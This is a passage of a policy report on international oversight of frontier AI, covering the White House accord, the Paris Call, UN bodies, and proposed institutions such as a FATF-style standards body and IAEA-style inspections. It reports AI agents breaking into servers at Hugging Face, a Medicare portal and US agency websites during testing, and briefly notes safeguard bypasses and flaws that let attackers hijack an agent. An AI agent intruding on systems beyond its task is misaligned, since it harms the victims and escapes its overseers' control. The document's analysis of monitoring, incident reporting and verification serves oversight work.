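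Embedded evaluators could check how well a company monitors new models during tests, the weakness that the summer's incidents exposed. According to a New York Times report summarised in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), OpenAI employees warned managers months before the Hugging Face attack that this monitoring was inadequate, and were told that testing had to keep to the release schedule. An evaluator who sat in on those tests might have heard the same warning and could have repeated it outside the company, if the contract allowed. But the pledges give no foreign government a right to choose the evaluators or read their findings.

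### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord encourages the companies to put controls on models during training, appoint a team to prevent unintended break-ins and hire an external auditor.

The auditor reports to an independent committee, which Mark Zuckerberg of Meta described as each company's own board of directors. Görgen points out that no public authority receives the reports or can impose a penalty. US House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that break the accord but did not specify them. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

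A careful auditor could still do some good, since directors may fear a lawsuit if they ignore a damaging written report. But the company hires the auditor and can hire a different one next year. Lee and Hedlin propose that an industry association or a government agency choose and pay auditors instead.

The accord gives foreign governments almost no oversight of American models. They get no right to inspect a model and no copy of the audit. A French regulator could request the audit report through the European Commission under the AI Act, but the Brazilian government has no legal means of requiring it.

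### What was signed in Paris

Six weeks later President Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video, for talks that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands signed it on 9 November. Ten companies also signed, including Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral, Cohere and Hugging Face, the victim of July's attack. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) lists all ten, citing the Canadian prime minister's office. Some reports mention seven companies, but that is the number whose executives took part in the talks.

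The American and Chinese governments, Google and Meta did not sign the declaration, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part in the talks. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* lists Japan as a supporter, but the Canadian list does not. Japan's prime minister said afterwards that countries could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026).

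ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the terms. Developers of advanced models promise to publish what they know about their models' abilities and risks, to let qualified independent experts evaluate them and to have ways of shutting them down. Governments promise secure channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale harm, including harm that crosses borders. Together they intend to:

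- agree on a common way of evaluating models, building on the institutes' network, with particular attention to cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control;
- publish results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in one public repository;
- improve early warnings and the reporting of serious incidents.

The repository may turn out to be the most useful of these. Today a Finnish official who wants to compare two companies' models has to read two long documents describing different tests. A standard format would make it obvious when a company had skipped a test.

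The Paris Call is not binding, and the French announcement gave no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a law and technology centre at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he has nothing against its contents but that they will not work without regulators to follow them up. His criticism applies less to Finland, France and the Netherlands, where the AI Act already requires several of the same things. Canada, Norway and Bahrain cannot yet enforce the promises companies made in the Paris Call.

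### What the United Nations can do

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two bodies for AI. One of them, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than as government representatives. It reviews the research and publishes an annual report and shorter briefs, including one on misaligned agents. Its mandate excludes military uses. The Assembly asked for findings that are relevant to policy but do not prescribe it, like those of the UN's climate panel.

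The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of governments, companies and researchers. The Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Participants discuss the panel's report and compare their own policies.

Neither body can make OpenAI hand over a model or a log file, or fine anyone. The panel depends on published research and on what companies choose to disclose. It is most useful to countries that have no testing institute, such as Sierra Leone, because its members can tell ministers there which dangers good evidence supports.

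These limits are one reason 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, asked UN members in September to explore a new institution that could "enable verification". The same day, Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). The Security Council can make binding decisions, but the United States can veto them.

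### Who would have to tell the Finnish foreign ministry?

Suppose an American company is testing an unreleased agent. On Monday the agent breaks into a server at Finland's foreign ministry and copies internal documents, and nobody in Helsinki notices. On Friday the company's security team discovers the break-in from its records.

Finland is a good test case because it belongs to the EU and signed the Paris Call, so more arrangements cover it than cover almost any other country.

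| Arrangement | Whom the developer must tell | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The AI Office and, where appropriate, Finnish authorities, if the Act covers the test and the break-in counts as a serious incident | "Without undue delay"; under the Code of Practice, five days for a serious cyberattack |
| US federal law | Nobody | None |
| California's law on frontier models | The state's emergency office, but probably not in this case | 15 days |
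| White House accord | Nobody outside the company | None |
| Paris Call | Nobody specific | None |
| AISI and the institutes' network | Nobody | None |
| UN panel and dialogue | Nobody | None |

If the company has signed the Code of Practice and accepts that it applies, it must report to regulators in Brussels by the following Wednesday. The company might argue that the Act does not cover tests, or that copying a few documents is not a "serious incident", which the Act defines by results such as a death, serious damage to property or a lasting disruption of critical infrastructure. The Code is clearer, because it lists serious cybersecurity breaches separately.

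The developer would send the report to the EU's AI Office, not to the ministry. The AI Office would presumably tell the Finnish government, but the AI Act doesn't require the developer to warn the victim.

European cybersecurity law probably requires the ministry to send an early warning to the national cyber authority within 24 hours of learning of the break-in. The ministry has no duty to report until it detects the break-in.

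The US government might not learn of the incident either. Lee and Hedlin note that no federal law requires developers to report safety incidents, and that bills to change this have stalled in Congress. California has had such a law since January 2026, but it mostly covers injuries, deaths and threats of catastrophe. Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is working on ways to report break-ins, but it is not a regulator. The incident channel between the United States and China would matter only if the ministry were Chinese.

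The first row of the table would not apply to a ministry in Nairobi. Kenya belongs to the institutes' network, but it would have to rely on the company to act responsibly, as Australia did. According to Görgen, OpenAI left the Australian case off the list of incidents it published with its reporting protocol in September.

### How much is voluntary access worth?

Anthropic did not share Mythos 5.1 with AISI, and because testing is voluntary, Britain could do nothing except complain. A tester that relies on developers for access may also hesitate to publish a harsh report, for fear of not receiving the next model. Nobody has shown that AISI has softened a finding for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it had.

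Voluntary testing has found real faults and got them fixed. In 2025 CAISI discovered two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that could operate a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent could take control of the computer it was using in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI sent the company more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse. The Commission has no comparable result from its first four months, though its testers have had much less time.

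Each argument is right about a different kind of fault. A company has good reason to let AISI look for a jailbreak before criminals find it, and will usually fix what AISI reports. It has much less reason to let outsiders discover that it skipped its own monitoring to meet a launch date. OpenAI did not notice when its agents got into the websites of two American government agencies. According to Görgen, researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, found the intrusions. To find faults of that kind, a regulator needs the power to demand records that the company would prefer to keep private, and of America's partners only the EU can back that demand with a serious fine.

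However, legal power does not guarantee access to the model. An EU official admitted to AFP that the months-long wait to test Mythos could happen again. If the Commission had already had its powers during the June order, it could have fined Anthropic for refusing to let Commission experts evaluate Mythos. But under Lutnick's letter, Anthropic might have faced American criminal penalties for agreeing, because those experts are foreigners.

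## What new international institutions are proposed, and could they work?

On 21 September 2026, at the United Nations in New York, Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, joined by 20 other leaders, asked governments to consider a new international institution for the most advanced AI models. They did not say what kind of institution they wanted, and proposed designs differ on whether it should inspect companies, grade countries or simply connect existing testing institutes.

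### The call from Finland and Norway

*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories, who represent 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the Commission. The countries include Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Turkey, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates. The United States, China, Britain and France are not on the list, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. More countries signed later, and Komaitis (2026), in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, put the number at more than 30 by mid-October.

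The leaders want companies to adopt open safety protocols, including mandatory tests before release, and to give qualified outsiders enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to agree on common standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to trusted testing. They also ask UN members to build on existing bodies and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and bring governments together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

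The leaders ask companies for "mandatory" tests, but only a government can make a test compulsory, and the leaders don't promise to pass such laws. They also don't name the threshold at which governments would have to meet. One possible threshold is completing AISI's simulated network attack, which Claude Mythos Preview did last spring. Governments would already have had to meet under that threshold, but the leaders don't say what governments would do then.

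Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, personally prefers a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026). He left the institution's form open because some governments are wary of the UN, and he hopes that the United States and China will eventually join. Jonas Gahr Støre, the Norwegian prime minister, also wants to use the G7 and Britain's coming presidency of the G20. The two men chose not to ask for a pause, although the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026) quotes Støre as saying that development must go no faster than people can control. WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, welcomed the call and repeated its request for a new institution.

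### Grading countries instead of companies

Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, sees little hope at present of a binding treaty between the United States and China. In a December article for Foreign Affairs, Trager (2026) proposes a standards body that would judge whether each country regulates its own developers properly, without ever sending inspectors into companies.

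His main model is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration, so no parliament had to ratify a treaty. The FATF assesses countries' laws and regulators and puts countries that fall short on a grey list or, in the worst cases, a black list. Banks elsewhere have to check transactions with black-listed countries more closely, and many stop doing business there because they fear a fine. The FATF has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 countries and territories have promised to follow its standards.

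This kind of pressure can influence fairly powerful countries. Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and South Africa, all signatories of the Finnish-Norwegian call, each spent roughly two to three years on the grey list earlier this decade and came off it after tightening their enforcement.

Members of Trager's AI body would agree on standards and write them into national law. The standards might ban models that pose serious biological dangers, require outside monitoring of developers, or let AI systems build their own successors only under strict supervision. Members would then trade AI technology only with countries that met the standards. They could refuse AI services from a country that failed, and refuse to sell it chips, chipmaking equipment or cloud computing. The Netherlands, for example, could withhold its lithography machines.

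The body would check compliance mainly by reading public documents, since anyone can look up whether American law makes developers report incidents. Trager would add information that developers agree to share and data from their computing providers. Such data can reveal a large training run, because a cloud company knows when one customer has rented 50,000 H100 chips, which can do about 10^26 calculations in sixty days.

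But Google and Meta own their data centres, so the supplier of computing power and the developer are the same company. The method would work better on Anthropic, which rents much of its computing power.

In an earlier version of the scheme, Trager et al. (2023) proposed that an international organisation certify countries in this way. To keep its certificate, a country might have to ban imports of products that depend on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to them. Otherwise, a certified country could profit by supplying an uncertified country when the others refused to.

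Aviation has a system much like this, in which governments judge one another's regulators. In May 2021 American officials decided that Mexico was not supervising its airlines to international standards, and those airlines could not open new routes to the United States until September 2023.

### Inspectors in the data centre

*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (News, 2026) reports that Støre also compares the proposed institution to the IAEA. The idea goes back to spring 2023, when three of OpenAI's founders proposed an "IAEA for superintelligence efforts" and Guterres supported them. Less than a year later, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) wrote that the search for a single institution had faded because the problems and the people involved were too varied.

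Countries that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let its inspectors weigh it, take samples, seal containers and install cameras. If the inspectors' measurements don't match the declaration, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. Inspectors from an AI agency could similarly count the chips in a data centre, because a large cluster uses as much electricity as a town and is hard to hide. It would be much harder for them to find out what the chips had been calculating.

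The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also exempts the countries that an AI agency would most need to inspect. The United States and China have nuclear weapons, so they admit the IAEA to some civilian sites only by choice. An AI treaty with the same rule would require inspections in countries such as Finland and Kenya, but not in the two countries where companies train nearly all frontier models. An AI inspection agency would therefore need the United States and China to accept more inspection than they ever have from the IAEA.

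Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) discuss a more drastic alternative, an international monopoly on building the most advanced AI. Monitoring would be less intrusive, presumably because inspectors would only have to check that nobody else was running a giant data centre. But countries could lose some of their sovereignty. The three researchers conclude that it is too soon to tell whether a monopoly, a system of inspections or a ban on spreading the technology is the most feasible.

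### A network without a centre

Komaitis agrees with the leaders about testing but doubts that it needs a central institution. His example is internet security. In 1988 a program called the Morris worm disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was chaotic. An emergency team formed in the United States afterwards, but it never became a world authority. Other countries and companies created their own teams, and in 1990 they founded a forum called FIRST to exchange what they learned.

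Komaitis proposes building on existing AI testing institutes and helping more countries develop their own expertise. The institutes would use shared methods, so that a government could compare an evaluation from London with one from Nairobi. Accreditation would show developers which institutes they could trust with a closed model. He points out that a researcher in Nairobi may notice risks with language or public services that someone in Silicon Valley would miss.

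The comparison with internet security is weakest on the most important point, the incentive to share information. Response teams share information about a worm because any of them could be its next victim, but a developer whose agent has broken into a stranger's server has good reasons to keep quiet. Komaitis admits that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and his network, like Britain's AISI, could examine closed models only if developers let it.

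### Tests as a condition of sale

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr's proposal would give developers a stronger reason to cooperate. In a Project Syndicate article, summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they suggest that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members open their combined market only to companies that meet common safety requirements, including tests before release and independent audits. They want the countries to agree on an agenda before an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027. The EU already has the legal power to set such conditions for its own market, so the plan would mainly increase the number of customers that companies could lose by not complying.

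*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) proposes starting instead with a US agency, created by Congress, that would review the security of frontier models and have emergency powers less blunt than the June order. The United States and its allies could later recognise each other's reviews, so that a model tested in one country would not have to repeat the whole process in another. "Chips for Peace", an older plan published in Lawfare, would have the United States and its allies regulate their own developers and share the benefits of safe AI with countries that would otherwise miss out, which would give poorer countries a reason to support the rules.

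The table compares the designs.

| Design | Who must consent | What is checked, and how | What follows a breach | If the United States or China stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trager's standards body | Governments, by a joint declaration | National laws, by reading them; developers, through data on computing power | The body lists the country, and members restrict AI trade with it | Members can still list it, at the risk of losing its technology |
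| Inspection agency like the IAEA | Governments, by treaty, including those that host the data centres | Chips and training records, by visits | A report to the agency's board and perhaps the Security Council, where both countries have a veto | Inspectors cannot enter its data centres |
| Komaitis's network | Testing institutes, and developers of closed models | Models, by shared tests | Publication, and penalties only where national law provides them | Institutes can test its open-weight models, but closed ones only by invitation |
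| LaForge and Orr's market bloc | The bloc's members, and developers that want to sell there | Models and companies, by tests and audits | The developer cannot sell in the bloc | The plan can still work, unless that government forbids its companies to comply |
| Rasser's agency with mutual recognition | Congress and the president, then allies | Models, by government review | Emergency measures under American law | It cannot begin without the United States; it can without China |

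### A developer refuses the test

Market access has worked as leverage on a small scale. In March 2023 Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT there. It restored the service four weeks later, after adding an age check and clearer privacy information. But those changes were easy to make, and ChatGPT was only four months old, so no Italian hospital relied on it yet.

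Suppose that LaForge and Orr's bloc requires a month of testing before each release, and Anthropic refuses. The company's revenue has recently been running at roughly $33 billion a year, a little over a third of it from abroad. The bloc's share is not public, but if it is half the foreign total, it comes to about $6 billion.

Passing the test would cost Anthropic far less than losing those sales. A month's delay would cost $100 million if the company lost a fifth of one month's sales in the bloc. Staff and computing power for the test might cost another $50 million. With four new models a year, the total would be $600 million, a tenth of what Anthropic would lose by refusing.

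Anthropic also could not easily cut its costs to match the lost sales. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* cites reports that the company has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over the coming decade, and that about 80 per cent of this is non-cancellable. The non-cancellable part averages about $41 billion a year, which Anthropic would owe whether or not anyone in Brazil or Germany bought its models. If it was short of computing power, though, it could sell Americans the capacity the bloc had been using.

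The bloc's own losses depend on how many developers refuse and how good the replacements are. In the table, customers value a model at twice what they pay for it and pay the same price for a replacement. All the figures except the rough $6 billion are invented to show how the bargaining works.

| | Anthropic refuses alone | All American developers refuse | All refuse, after years of growing dependence |
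|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' lost sales a year | $6 billion | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Value of the service to customers a year | $12 billion | $40 billion | $40 billion |
| How much less the replacement is worth | 10 per cent | 40 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Bloc's loss a year | $1.2 billion | $16 billion | $28 billion |

If Anthropic alone refuses the test, its customers move to a competitor that passed, and the bloc loses a fifth as much as Anthropic does. Anthropic would therefore expect the bloc to carry out its threat, and would probably take the test.

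If every American developer refuses, customers have to use weaker models and the losses are nearly equal. The bloc's losses would also be more visible, because hospitals would complain to ministers within hours, while the developers would report lower sales at the end of the quarter.

The last column holds spending constant to isolate the effect of dependence. By then, hospitals and banks have built more of their work around American models, so a replacement is much less useful to them. The bloc now loses more than the developers do, so they can guess that it will back down. Valtonen, the Finnish foreign minister, told her London audience about a fourteen-year-old who speaks kindly to ChatGPT in case machines become smarter than people. She thinks Europe has been treating its suppliers much the same way.

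A bloc could make its threat more believable by applying it only to new models. A hospital would keep the version it already uses and miss only the improvements, while the developer would be unable to sell its latest product there. Governments could start by refusing to buy untested models for their own ministries, which would mean giving up even less.

The developers might not resist. Anthropic has said that it wants a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" of AI development, and OpenAI's chief scientist has written in favour of coordinating to slow down, according to the Center for American Progress. A refusal by the US government would be much harder to deal with. A bloc that shut Anthropic out for refusing a test during the June order would have been punishing the company for obeying American law.

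Washington could also weaken the bloc by withholding the best models, because countries cannot threaten to refuse models they are not offered. Leicht's *Locked Down* describes American officials as limiting access to frontier models to select groups of trusted partners.

### Could anyone put the United States on a list?

Trager's standards body would soon face a similar problem. If its standards required national laws on incident reporting, the United States would fail to meet them, because it has no such federal law. The other members would then have to list the United States as non-compliant and restrict trade with it, even though it supplies most of their models and chips. This would require the same threat over ASML's machines that European governments already find so hard to make.

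The FATF has never tried anything comparable. For years its black list has consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. In 2016 its assessors gave the United States their lowest grade because it let people hide who owned a company, but the FATF did not list it. Congress passed a law requiring companies to disclose their owners at the start of 2021, but in March 2025 the Treasury stopped enforcing it against American companies. Peer review probably helped to change American law, but the change took more than four years, and one administration was able to undo most of it.

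Trager thinks the United States and China are both likely to join the body he proposes, especially if their trading partners do. The United States helped found the FATF, and China joined it in 2007. But the Trump administration has ruled out international regulation of AI, and Trump says that slowing development would help China catch up, according to Boston 25 News' *Bessent* (2026).

China may be easier to recruit than the United States. *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (Wong and Fedasiuk, 2026) describes Beijing as a supporter of UN-led rules and Washington as wary of international forums. It argues that the United States should take part so that China does not write the standards. That argument might persuade American officials who care little about AI safety.

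A body that grades laws has an advantage over a treaty organisation because a country can meet its standards without joining. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Democrats to hold at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, but he sees signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might get that much support. Such a law could bring the United States closer to an international standard even if Trump refused to deal with the body that set it.

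Laws are hard to grade when the rules are secret. De Mooy (2026) reports in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House has said it will not publish its framework for testing models before release. In June, Dean Ball, who had helped write Trump's AI Action Plan, complained in *What Should Be Done* that the administration did not seem to know which standards a company had to meet. De Mooy suggests that the administration publish the thresholds that trigger a review and keep the test methods classified. American export rules for encryption worked this way, stating the key length that required a licence. Publishing the thresholds would at least let outsiders judge whether they were sensible.

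A good law may not work in practice. Since 2013 the FATF has also graded how effective countries' rules are, and its assessors visit each country to interview officials and banks. The body Trager proposes would need similar checks. If it reviewed only statutes, it could give full marks to a country whose developers were required by law to report break-ins but took weeks to notice them.

### What could inspectors verify?

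Governments will not accept limits on their own developers if they cannot tell whether a rival is keeping to them. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, makes this objection to a conditional slowdown, arguing that Washington would probably not accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it. Any agreement that limits training would face the same problem.

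Part of the problem may have a technical solution. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 10,000 stretches, saves the model's weights at the end of each, and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of every saved copy. The fingerprints do not reveal the weights, but the developer cannot change a saved copy later without changing its fingerprint. Inspectors then choose 60 stretches at random, and the developer repeats them on its own computers while the inspectors watch. The results should match the saved copies.

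If the developer lied about 5 per cent of the stretches of its training, inspectors who checked 60 stretches at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of catching the lie, because the chance that all 60 checks miss it is 0.95^60, or about 5 per cent. The developer would have to repeat only 0.6 per cent of its training.

Small differences between machines can change the results slightly, so inspectors would have to decide how close a match to accept. They would also learn nothing about undeclared data centres, and to find those they would need chip sales records, electricity data or satellite pictures. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the United States speed up work on verification technology for parties that distrust each other, which implies that the technology is not ready.

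Checks on training would not have caught the agents that got into the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, because those agents did the damage while they were running. Inspectors would have had to look at the records of what the agents did. Sampling those records works badly when break-ins are rare. If one agent run in a million ends in a break-in, inspectors who read 10,000 random records have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one.

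Inspectors could do better by testing the company's own monitoring. They could stage a harmless break-in by an agent, without warning the security team, and measure how long the team takes to notice and report it. A company that needed eight weeks would fail. The drill would require access to the developer's internal systems, which a body on the IAEA model could in theory have. Trager's body, which only grades countries, would not have that access, but it could require its members' own regulators to run such drills.

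### Too slow, or captured?

Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, warn that most institutions, including governments, cannot keep up with AI. A new international body would have to keep up while still hiring staff, and creating one can take years. The IAEA, for example, opened in 1957, three and a half years after President Eisenhower proposed it.

Trager believes that the body he proposes could be working within months, and the FATF's early history partly supports him. The FATF issued its first recommendations in April 1990, nine months after the summit that created it, and adopted new rules on terrorist financing within weeks of the attacks of 11 September 2001. But it did not publish its first list of uncooperative countries until June 2000, almost eleven years after it began. Even nine months is a long time in AI. At the rate AISI measured,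 the length of hacking task that models can handle would nearly quadruple in that time.

Komaitis's network would be quicker to start because many of the institutes already exist. MacCarthy and Schonander, in *How the US and China Can Cooperate to Reduce Urgent AI Risks*, also prefer to start small, with American and Chinese experts exchanging methods for testing models. They think this could grow into a wider network, but one that should stay technical rather than become a global regulator. Neither plan would give anyone the power to stop a dangerous release.

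A body with that power would attract people who wanted to control it. Ball's *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* argues against a single licensing agency even within the United States. He thinks the risks are too varied for one organisation to handle, and he expects both the AI industry and its opponents to put pressure on it. He would instead have private organisations verify companies' safety claims. This would spread the power, but a company that can choose its verifier may choose a lenient one.

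Rasser responds to the fear that companies would capture an agency by pointing out that, under the present system, unvalidated private claims can already decide what the public may use. Companies' claims shaped two decisions in 2026, although there was no agency for them to capture. In April, Anthropic held back Mythos Preview as too dangerous. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator had the authority to demand that decision. In June, an unpublished report from Amazon led the government to restrict two models.

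Rasser's reply is convincing for a national agency that has its own experts and publishes its reasons, but less so for a world body, where a few governments could bargain over which models pass. If the body only published grades and let each country decide how to act on them, this danger would be smaller, because a government could ignore a grade it distrusted, but the body would also be weaker.

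The UN may be the wrong place for a body that must make quick decisions and have access to secret models. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, argues that the UN would do better to work on technical standards and ethics than to set up a large research organisation. This work would fit one part of Stubb and Støre's request, but verification would probably have to begin outside the UN.

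### Would it take a crisis?

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress towards global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis, once the consequences of doing nothing are too serious to ignore. Events since its publication in March partly support this. The call from Finland and Norway, the White House accord and the Paris Call all followed the summer's break-ins by AI agents. But none of them is binding, so the break-ins were apparently not alarming enough to produce obligations.

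Campaigners had hoped that governments would act without a crisis. In September 2025 the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do, with strong enforcement. Its supporters include Trager, the Chinese developer Z.ai and an AI safety institute in Beijing, which suggests that experts can agree on some things despite the US-China rivalry. Governments have not reached such an agreement, and the deadline is a few weeks away.

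A crisis can also push governments apart. In June, a reported jailbreak led Washington to shut out its closest allies within about a day. After a serious attack by an AI agent, a government might close its networks to foreign models or accuse a rival of sending the agent. It would have little patience for negotiating common tests.

The Chernobyl disaster shows that governments can agree on new rules quickly after a crisis if an international institution has already worked on the problem. The Soviet Union did not warn its neighbours when the reactor exploded in April 1986, and Swedish workers discovered the fallout at their own power station. Five months later, governments adopted a convention that requires countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect others. They could move that fast because the IAEA already existed, and its experts had published guidelines on reporting such accidents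 the year before.
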